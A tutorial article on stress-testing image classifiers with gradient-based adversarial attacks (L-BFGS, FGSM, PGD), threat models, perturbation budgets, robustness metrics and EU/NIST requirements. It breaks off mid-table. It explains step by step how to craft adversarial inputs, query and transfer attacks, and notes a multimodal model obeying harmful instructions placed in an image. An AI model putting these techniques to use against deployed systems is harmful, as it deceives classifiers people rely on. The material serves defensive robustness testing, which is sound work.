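# Stress-testing AI models with gradient-based attacks: FGSM, PGD and adversarial patches

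## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the correct label stays the same. The best-known cases are photographs. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson, 2018), the notes of an MIT lecture, shows a picture of a pig with a faint layer of computed noise added. A person still sees a pig, but the classifier now labels it "airliner". The weakness is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces it to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier, and lists later cases in speech recognition, video and malware detection.

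Gradient-based attacks find adversarial examples by calculation. A gradient lists how fast a result changes when each input changes slightly. For an image, it shows which pixels to brighten or darken to push a model towards an error. Testers run these attacks on their own models to learn how badly the models can fail.

### Searching for worst cases

An ordinary test draws typical inputs, usually images that the developers kept out of training, and counts how many the model labels correctly. This estimates average performance well but is poor at detecting rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) compare a system that never fails with one that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials of the second system have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so random testing will almost always give both systems a perfect score.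 A deliberate search for inputs that cause failures can distinguish the two systems.

Tests of this second kind are generally called red teaming. Vassilev and colleagues define red teaming as a structured effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Gradient-based stress testing is a narrow and rather mathematical form of it. The tester acts as the attacker, decides in advance which changes to the input are allowed, and uses the model's gradients to search for an allowed change that makes the model fail.

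Testing a model with adversarial attacks is useful even when nobody expects a real one. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary cannot make a system misbehave, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't either. This argument holds only for randomness within the range of changes the adversary could make, so a test that searches over faint pixel noise gives no assurance about how the model will handle fog.

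### The loss and its two gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The classifier turns the list into one score per class, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

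The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model's output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. In symbols, the loss is L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), x for the image and y for its correct label.

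Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights so as to make the loss small:

min over θ of L(θ, x, y), averaged over the training set.

An attack, as Belyaeva and colleagues set it out, holds the weights fixed and changes the image so as to make the loss large:

max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y).

The perturbation δ is the change that the attacker adds to the image. A gradient-based attack chooses δ using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, while training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. Backpropagation computes both, so anyone who can train a network already has the tools to attack it.

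A toy model with two pixels and two classes shows the difference between training a model and attacking it. Let the weights be (2, −1) and the image (0.6, 0.4). The score for the correct class is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. The gradient with respect to the weights is (−0.19, −0.12). A training step moves the weights in the opposite direction, to about (2.19, −0.88), which raises the probability of the correct class to 0.72. The gradient with respect to the input is (−0.62, +0.31), so the loss grows if the first pixel gets darker and the second brighter. An attacker who changes each pixel by 0.1 in those directions gets the image (0.5, 0.5), a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. The effect is modest with two pixels, but with thousands of pixels, many small changes add up.

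Belyaeva and colleagues also conclude from the two formulas that adversarial examples should not be very surprising. Standard training minimises the average loss over the data, with no term for an adversary, so a model can do very well on this objective and still have errors a short distance from almost every image.

### How large a change is allowed

Without a limit on δ the attacker could simply replace the pig with an airliner. The limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and a norm is the ruler that measures δ against it. Two norms do most of the work in this field:

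- The L∞ norm is the largest change made to any single pixel value.
- The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change: square every individual change, add up the squares, and take the root.

For a change of +3, −4 and 0 to three pixel values, the L∞ norm is 4 and the L2 norm is 5.

The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. In a 3,072-value image with values from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), changing one value from 0 to 1 gives an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm of 1. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L∞ norm of 0.031 but an L2 norm of about 1.74. An L∞ budget therefore allows every value to change, as long as each change is small.

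*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) treats 8/255 as the standard L∞ budget in its tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The denominator is 255 because computers store images with 256 brightness levels, numbered from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, an attacker can change a pixel value of 120 to anything between 112 and 128. A value of 250 can fall to 242 but can rise only to 255. The budget is about 3% of the full range, and the attacker can change every value in the image by up to that much at once.

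Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier should not react to differences smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, because an 8-bit image discards them. A perturbation budget of 8/255 is well above that limit, so the claim that the correct label has not changed depends on what people see in the picture.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can reach

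An untargeted attack on a classifier f succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, so that f(x + δ) ≠ y. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label t, so that f(x + δ) = t. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not vice versa, so their success rates are not comparable. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. For example, a malware author wants the detector to label a malicious file as benign, and Carlini and colleagues note that the opposite mistake may be of no interest.

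The attacker's access to the model matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which may be a full set of confidence scores or just the winning label. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. By their account, even with black-box access, recent methods can estimate the information they need with relatively few queries, typically under a thousand.

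In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, computes adversarial examples on it with white-box access, and tries them on the target. This works because different models often make the same mistakes, though how often varies a great deal.

White-box testing is the stricter choice because a model that withstands an attacker with full access should also withstand one with less, but the reverse does not follow. This assumes the white-box attack uses that access effectively, which a poorly executed attack may not do.

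### The discovery in deep networks, and its cost

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. (A group led by Battista Biggio independently found gradient-based attacks in the same year.) Szegedy's group had expected image networks to be stable under tiny changes, since a tiny change does not turn one object into another. They set out to find, for a given image x and a chosen wrong label l, the smallest change r that produces the label:

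minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

This problem is hard to solve exactly, because the condition on the label is either met or not, with nothing in between. They replaced the condition with a smooth loss term and minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l). Lowering the loss moves the prediction towards the wrong label l, and the constant c controls how heavily large changes are penalised. If c is too high, the image changes too little to flip the label, and if it is too low, the label flips but the change is larger than necessary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the remaining step as a line search for the value of c that gives the closest adversarial example. For each value tried, the group ran L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the function.

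The search succeeded for every network and every sample tested. The examples shown for AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition challenge, were randomly chosen photographs that it labelled correctly before the change and "ostrich" afterwards. The root-mean-square distortion per pixel value averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, or less than two brightness levels out of 255.

Their comparison with random noise is the clearest evidence that a perturbation's direction matters more than its size. On the MNIST handwritten digits, two small networks, each with two hidden layers, had a 100% error rate on adversarial versions of the training images, at average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065. Random Gaussian noise of strength 0.1, larger than either distortion, caused no errors in the same networks. In another demonstration, noise of strength 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the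 classifier still got 51% of them right.

Szegedy and colleagues also made the first measurements of transfer between deep networks, and the results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. They split the MNIST training set into two non-overlapping halves and trained networks of identical design on each. Adversarial examples computed for one network caused an error rate of only 5.9% in the other, against about 2% on clean images. When they enlarged the same changes to a strength of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that strength gave 2.7%. The networks did share a weakness, but a change just large enough to fool one often failed to fool the other. All these transfer results come from small, non-convolutional networks.

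The L-BFGS method was slow. Each value of c required its own optimisation, with many passes through the network, and the search had to be repeated for every image. The obvious use for adversarial examples was to train on them, and Szegedy's group had some early success with this on MNIST. But Goodfellow and colleagues wrote a year later that L-BFGS took so much computation that it had made wide experiments difficult and this kind of training impractical. Their replacement, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step along the sign of the input gradient.

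### Three scores from one test

The L-BFGS search measures robustness as the distance from each image to the nearest input that the model misclassifies. Most current tests instead fix the perturbation budget and count how many images the model still classifies correctly under attack. Such a test produces three percentages.

Suppose a model correctly labels 90 of 100 test images before any attack, so its clean accuracy is 90%. After an attack with ε = 8/255, it still labels 45 of those 90 correctly. Jung and Szyller give the commonly used definitions. Robust accuracy is the share of the full test set that the model still labels correctly, here 45 out of 100, or 45%. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct images on which the attack succeeds, here 45 out of 90, or 50%. The ten images the model mislabeled before the attack lower its robust accuracy but are excluded from the attack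 success rate.

For an untargeted attack, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack's success rate, so robust accuracy here is 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. A poor model can therefore have a low attack success rate, as in the case of a second invented model.

| | Correct when clean | Correct under attack | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 45% | 45 of 90 = 50% |
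| Model B | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 42% | 18 of 60 = 30% |

Model B is right less often than Model A both with and without the attack, even though its attack success rate is much lower. A success rate is even more misleading when its denominator isn't stated, since a tester who counts every wrong answer out of 100 would report 55% for Model A.

Robust accuracy also depends on the attack, because it reflects only the failures that one search found, and a better search can find more. Carlini and colleagues explain that the true worst case is usually intractable to compute for a neural network, so testers have to approximate it. The 45% is therefore an upper bound on the model's real worst-case accuracy on these images and within this budget.

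Robust accuracy is also an average over images, so it can hide very weak spots. Jung and Szyller tested this by planting some. They picked CIFAR-10 training images close to a decision boundary (the border where the predicted class changes) and replaced each one's label with the runner-up class. They then trained a model with these "canaries" as 1% of its data, using adversarial training, a defence that trains on attacked images. At ε = 8/255, targeted attacks succeeded 36.82% of the time on ordinary images, while attacks pushing the learned canaries back to their true labels succeeded 91.10% of the time. This shows that a model with a respectable average can still have points where attacks almost always succeed. The 91% figure doesn't estimate how any natural group of images would fare, because the canaries were deliberately given false labels.

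## Choosing the attacker, the allowed changes and the pass mark

A robust accuracy of 45% is meaningful only if the reader knows which attack, budget and images produced it. A red team therefore settles these before running any tests, in a threat model, which is a written statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and allowed actions. Carlini and colleagues argue that even research with no security purpose needs one, because without it a claim of robustness is often impossible to disprove or trivially false. A threat model also stops the team from trying several budgets and reporting only the one that gives the best result.

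In an invented example, a bank's phone app photographs a cheque, and a small image classifier reads the handwritten amount digit by digit.

### Starting from the harm

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, advises testers to start from the damage an attack could do and work backwards to the ways of causing it. Teams that start from a favourite attack technique are less likely to find anything that matters in practice. The damage depends on the use as much as on the model, so the same language model carries far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.

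With the cheque reader, the worry is that the bank will pay more than the cheque states. Reading a 1 as a 7 costs the bank money, while the opposite error probably leads to a complaint and a correction. The test should therefore use a targeted attack that tries to make the model read digits as higher ones, and it should include plenty of images of low digits.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models by whether they disrupt the service, corrupt its outputs or expose private information. Adversarial examples corrupt the outputs of a model that has already been trained. If the bank worries more about someone tampering with the training data, or extracting customers' details from the model, it needs other tests, because a perfect score against altered cheques would be no evidence that the model resists either attack.

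### Matching the attack to the access

The attacker's access largely determines which methods are available.

| What the attacker can reach | Suitable attack |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Gradient-based attack |
| Confidence scores for chosen inputs | Repeated queries that estimate the gradient, or random trials |
| Only the winning label | Repeated queries that search along the decision boundary |
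| A similar model or similar training data, but no answers from the target | Transfer from a substitute model |

An attacker who can see the model's confidence scores can estimate the gradient by querying the model. Raising one pixel value by a small amount h and then lowering it by h gives two losses, and their difference divided by 2h approximates that value's entry in the gradient. A full estimate for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, takes 6,144 queries. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient in one backward pass. Practical query attacks use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once, and some, such as Square Attack, skip the gradient and try random changes.

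An attacker who sees only the model's labels can start from an image the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. Carlini and colleagues note that the best-known method of this kind, the Boundary Attack, often finds changes about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries. In 2019 they considered it normal for a black-box attack to use more than 100,000 queries. Recent methods need under a thousand, according to Vassilev and colleagues, although the number still varies with the model and the budget.

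For a transfer attack, Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute model that is as similar to the target as possible and trained on the same data. The tester should keep the altered images that the substitute gets wrong with high confidence, since these are more likely to fool the target. Images that fool several substitutes are even more likely to fool the target.

The attacker's level of access to the model can change the score a great deal. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks to resist attack, then tested them with white-box attacks, which use the network's weights, and transfer attacks, which do not. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks. On MNIST the figures were 89% and 95%. Testing with transfer attacks alone would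 have overestimated the CIFAR-10 network's worst-case accuracy by at least 18 points.

Testers run white-box attacks on their own systems, even when no outsider could do the same, mainly because they assume that the attacker knows the design. Cryptographers have long made this assumption (Kerckhoffs' principle), and Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine-learning defences. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. They give the example of a secret that fails this test, a fixed random vector that a defence adds to the network's output. An attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

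White-box testing is also easy for the owner, who already has the weights. Its results stay useful longer than those of a query attack, because a model that withstood only the query methods of 2019 might not withstand the more efficient ones that followed.

Carlini and colleagues warn against limiting the attacker's computing effort too tightly. Few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

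### Defining the allowed changes

Mądry and colleagues write the allowed changes as a set S. For an L∞ budget,

S = {δ : −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every pixel value i}.

They chose this set to approximate "looks the same to a person", and called for richer measures of similarity. The approximation is crude. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but where a black edge meets a white background, some pixel values change by the full range, far more than any usual L∞ budget allows. A model can therefore do well on an L∞ test and still fail on slightly shifted images. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing rotations and shifts separately when a defence claims to be robust in general.

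Outside images, the size of the change may not matter. A malware author can alter a program freely, as long as it still does its damage and evades the detector. Network traffic has its own constraints because its features depend on one another. For example, changing the packet count without the byte total may produce a record that no real connection could generate. Vassilev and colleagues describe two studies of security data in which attacks borrowed from continuous domains such as images produced infeasible examples like this.

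The usual image test also assumes that the attacker can edit the pixels directly. A cheque fraudster controls the ink, but the lighting, the phone's camera and the app's cropping all affect how that ink appears in the image the classifier receives. A realistic set S for this attacker consists of marks on paper, which may be dark and obvious as long as a clerk would still read the right amount.

Testing several sets of allowed changes reveals more of a model's weaknesses, but averaging the results can hide the worst one. Suppose a model keeps 60% accuracy under L∞ changes, 50% under L2 changes and 20% under rotations. The average is about 43%, but an attacker who can choose among the three can reduce accuracy to 20% or less. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models tested across several norms.

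Once a team has stated which changes are allowed, it should judge the robustness claim against those changes. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5. An attack that succeeds with an L∞ change below 0.1 but exceeds the L2 limit does not refute that claim, though it does show that the defence may be of limited use.

### Setting the budget

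Three L∞ budgets are common in the literature. The last column of the table gives the largest straight-line change each one permits, which is ε times the square root of the number of values in the input.

| Images | Values per image | Usual L∞ budget | Largest possible L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet photographs (224 × 224 pixels) | 150,528 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 6.1 |

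Talluri traces the CIFAR-10 budget to Mądry and colleagues, whose experiments also established a budget of 0.3 for MNIST. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses 4/255 for ImageNet. These budgets are conventions that make results comparable, and a tester has no reason to assume that they match the limits of human vision or what a particular attacker can do.

The MNIST budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 one because MNIST images have much stronger contrast. The digits are nearly pure white strokes on a black background. With ε = 0.3, a background value of 0 can rise to at most 0.3 and a stroke value of 1 can fall no lower than 0.7, so the strokes remain brighter than the background. Colour photographs depend on much finer differences. Carlini and colleagues say that people can often still read a digit under noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images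 unrecognisable.

A budget can also be so large that the test becomes meaningless. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each may move by 0.5 or more, an attacker can set every value to 0.5, which turns every image in the test set into the same grey square. The model has to give that square a single label, so with ten equally common classes it cannot be right more than 10% of the time. Carlini and colleagues use this to check published results. If someone reports a higher score at that budget, the attack has failed.

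The same reasoning applies to smaller budgets. If two images with different correct labels differ by no more than 2ε in any pixel value, the image halfway between them is within the budget of both. Any label the model gives the halfway image will be wrong for at least one of the two. When people also misread an altered image, the model's error is not good evidence of a flaw.

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) show how strongly the budget affects the outcome. They trained a small network to 98.63% clean accuracy on MNIST, then attacked it with FGSM, which takes one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps.

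| Budget ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

With a perturbation budget of 0.05, the network looks robust, but at the conventional 0.3 it misclassifies almost every input. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets, up to one at which the attack always succeeds.

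### Deciding what counts as failure

A rule such as "the model must keep 90% accuracy under attack" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the budget, ε. The MNIST network above passes at ε = 0.05 and fails at 0.10. A pass mark of 50% at ε = 0.15 specifies the budget but not the attack, and the network passes under FGSM but fails under PGD. The rule has to specify both, and it should allow for stronger attacks that the team finds later.

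The team should also set a minimum for clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues point out that where attacks are rare and the resulting errors do little harm, robustness may not justify any loss of ordinary accuracy. If the model is allowed to refuse to answer, the team needs to limit how often it refuses normal inputs, because a model that refuses everything never gives a wrong answer.

For some harms a percentage is the wrong measure. If one successful attack could empty an account or injure someone, a single reproducible failure should be enough to fail the system. For the cheque reader, the bank might run two tests with different scopes:

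| Choice | Test of a likely fraudster | Worst-case test of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The app pays more than the cheque states | The classifier reads a digit as a higher one |
| Access | Submits cheques and sees the amount read | Weights and gradients |
| Allowed changes | Pen marks on paper | Any change to the pixels within the budget |
| Budget | 20 submissions, and a clerk still reads the right amount | L∞ change of at most 0.3 |
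| Failure | One overpayment that no clerk reviews | PGD succeeds on more than 5% of digits read correctly before the attack |

The numbers are invented, and a real bank would have to justify them by its losses and its other controls.

### The objection that real attackers seldom compute gradients

A fraudster would probably never run the test in the right-hand column. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that adversarial examples or gradient computations had caused a real incident. They then examined phishing pages that a security company's deep-learning detector could not classify with confidence. The team's slides give about 9,000 such pages for July 2022, but Vassilev and colleagues give 4,600, of which the team identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked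 or blurred images without using optimisation.

Attackers use simple methods elsewhere too. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else in the second half of 2020. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

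The objection also applies to what researchers choose to attack, because a deployed model is usually one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a stack of layers, all of which an attacker has to get past. The early layers block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The same group reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the attackers' labour.

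Bullwinkel and colleagues reach a similar view from Microsoft's tests, in which basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. They recommend trying simple attacks on the whole system first. In one test, a model that accepts both pictures and text usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when the instructions were written in the picture. They base their conclusion on experience and case studies, not on a controlled comparison of attack methods. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises the same objection for network intrusion detectors, because outsiders cannot see the detectors' gradients and the detectors are not designed to answer outsiders' queries.

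This evidence shows what attackers commonly do, but is weaker on what they never do. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have excluded any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. A faint perturbation that worked might also never reach an incident database. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 industrial practitioners, found that the threat models behind the six most studied kinds of attack all apply in practice, but that researchers often give the attacker more access than is common.

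Worst-case testing is justified even if attackers can't compute gradients. A successful white-box attack proves that a harmful input exists within the allowed set, and that input still exists when the attacker lacks access to the model, though it is harder to find. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that attackers without gradients could run much the same search by trying random neighbouring changes and keeping the best. The paper assumes this and does not measure it, and the gradient does help by identifying the changes most worth trying. Carlini and colleagues go further, arguing that a model that fails against small norm-limited changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

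A classifier that withstands every pixel change of up to 8/255 may still be fooled by a cropped logo. So the gradient test is best used in addition to cheap, realistic attacks on the whole system, which most teams should run first. The bank should begin by testing with pens and paper. If the classifier then also fails the worst-case test, the bank knows it is relying on its other controls, such as a clerk who checks large amounts.

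### What official documents ask for

None of the main official texts sets a budget or a minimum robust accuracy. NIST published the current edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, AI 100-2 E2025, in March 2025 and posted a corrected file that April. This voluntary guidance recommends testing defences with strong attacks designed around them, and measuring robustness together with accuracy and other qualities. It also says that results from different papers routinely can't be compared because their assumptions and methods differ. It doesn't recommend an acceptable level of risk, since that depends on the application.

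US agencies have also paid for testing tools. The defence research agency DARPA announced its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019 and funded defences and shared software for evaluating them. NIST's Dioptra is a free testbed for running attacks under repeatable conditions and measuring how much a model's performance drops. These tools make tests easier to repeat, but the team still has to choose the threat model.

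Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires AI systems classed as high-risk to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and the systems' security measures must cover adversarial examples, among other attacks, "where appropriate". The article does not specify a norm, an ε or a required attack, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between their legal terms and those used in machine-learning research.

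These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them and has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (in fields such as biometrics, employment and education) and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

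The delay gives European standards bodies time to specify how providers can comply (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the first of these standards for high-risk systems, EN 18286:2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). It covers quality management, so a provider who wants to test for adversarial examples now has to choose and defend a budget and a pass mark.

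## The fast gradient sign method as a first test

After a team sets its perturbation budget and pass mark, it can start with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the gradient-based attack that needs the least computation. FGSM takes only one step, so attacking a batch of images takes about as much computation as one training step on them. Undefended image classifiers usually fail this test badly. A model that passes may still fail a stronger attack with the same perturbation budget.

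### Deriving the attack

The attacker wants the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. Finding it exactly is usually intractable, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with a straight-line approximation around the original image:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where gᵢ is the input gradient's entry for pixel value i. An L∞ budget lets the attacker choose each δᵢ between −ε and +ε without regard to the others, so the attacker can maximise each product gᵢδᵢ separately. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. Together these choices give the FGSM formula:

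x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values |gᵢ|. The step uses only the signs of the gradient, so a pixel value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. With an L2 budget, the best step would instead be proportional to the gradient.

The attack on the two-pixel model in the first section was an FGSM step with ε = 0.1. The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.093, but it actually rises by 0.103. In a deep network, the prediction can be much less accurate.

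In practice the attack takes six steps:

1. Run the image through the model and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Backpropagate to the pixels, leaving the weights unchanged.
3. Replace each entry of the gradient with its sign (+1, −1 or 0).
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the image.
5. Clip any value below 0 or above 1 back to that limit.
6. Run the altered image through the model and record the label.

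The budget must be in the same units as the pixels. Many models rescale their inputs, and a step of 8/255 after rescaling changes the image by a different amount than a step of 8/255 before it.

The targeted version lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label t, so its sign is reversed:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)).

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) set the target class t to the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. This avoids easy successes such as changing the prediction from one breed of dog to another.

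### How small changes add up

An invented linear model shows why one step can do so much damage. It has 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight has a size of 0.02, some positive and some negative. The score for the correct class is the sum of each weight times its pixel value. With ε = 8/255, FGSM moves every pixel value in the direction that lowers the score, and the total shift is

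3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93.

Random noise that adds +ε or −ε to each value by coin toss is just as large in both the L∞ and the L2 norm. Its effects mostly cancel out, however, and the typical (root-mean-square) shift is only

√3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 0.035.

The attack is therefore about 55 (√3,072) times as effective as the noise. If the score starts at 1, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.73. FGSM cuts that to 0.28, while the noise typically changes it by less than 0.01. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the ratio would be 388.

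### The first results

The best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues is a photograph of a panda. After one FGSM step, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled it "gibbon". The step size of 0.007 corresponded to the smallest brightness difference that an 8-bit image can store. They also attacked whole test sets:

| Model and data | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
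|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The softmax classifier is a linear model with one set of weights per class. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images, whose values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it isn't directly comparable with 8/255.

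FGSM was also fast enough to use during training. The same group trained a maxout network on clean images and FGSM images with equal weight, recomputing the FGSM images as the network changed. Its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate under FGSM at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. The 17.9% figure covers only the attack used in training. On the images it still misclassified, the network's average confidence was 81.4%.

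### Rival explanations for adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are nearly linear. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, and in a nearly linear model with many inputs, small changes add up as in the example above. Szegedy's group had earlier suggested that deep networks are highly non-linear, and that this creates rare pockets of the input space where adversarial examples lie.

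The success of a single straight step is evidence for this view, since such a step should seldom hit a rare pocket. When the group moved an MNIST image further along the FGSM direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. Linearity could also explain why attacks transfer between models. On images that both a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier got wrong, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear model that responds only to inputs close to stored examples, still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked images, but its average confidence in those answers was 1.2%.

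In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) found the argument about many inputs unconvincing. Adding pixels increases both the shift an attacker can cause and the original score, so the ratio between them stays the same. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling either classifier on 99% of the digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel. In the invented model above, a shift of 1.93 is damaging only because the score started near 1.

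They also built a task on which a linear model has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so an attacker can change its output only by visibly changing the right half. So linearity alone is not enough to cause adversarial examples.

Their own explanation is the angle of the decision boundary. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, like points on a nearly flat sheet of paper. A boundary can cut through the sheet at a right angle or a very shallow one. Both separate the points almost equally well, but the shallow boundary passes close to every point, so a tiny step off the sheet crosses it. In one calculation, tilting a boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changed the label of only 0.2% of the data.

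Tanay and Griffin link the tilt to overfitting. When they replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white task with pure noise and trained a classifier without regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting), the boundary tilted by 97% of a right angle. Barely visible, noise-like changes then fooled the classifier. With regularisation, the tilt was about 3%. The result is good evidence about linear classifiers, but they only hypothesise that it extends to deep networks.

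Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the model's errors come from real patterns in the data. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f(x) is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to point to the correct class. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Features that are useful but not robust help a model on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse them with changes that people don't notice.

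To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard model assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

| Training labels | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images |
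|---|---|
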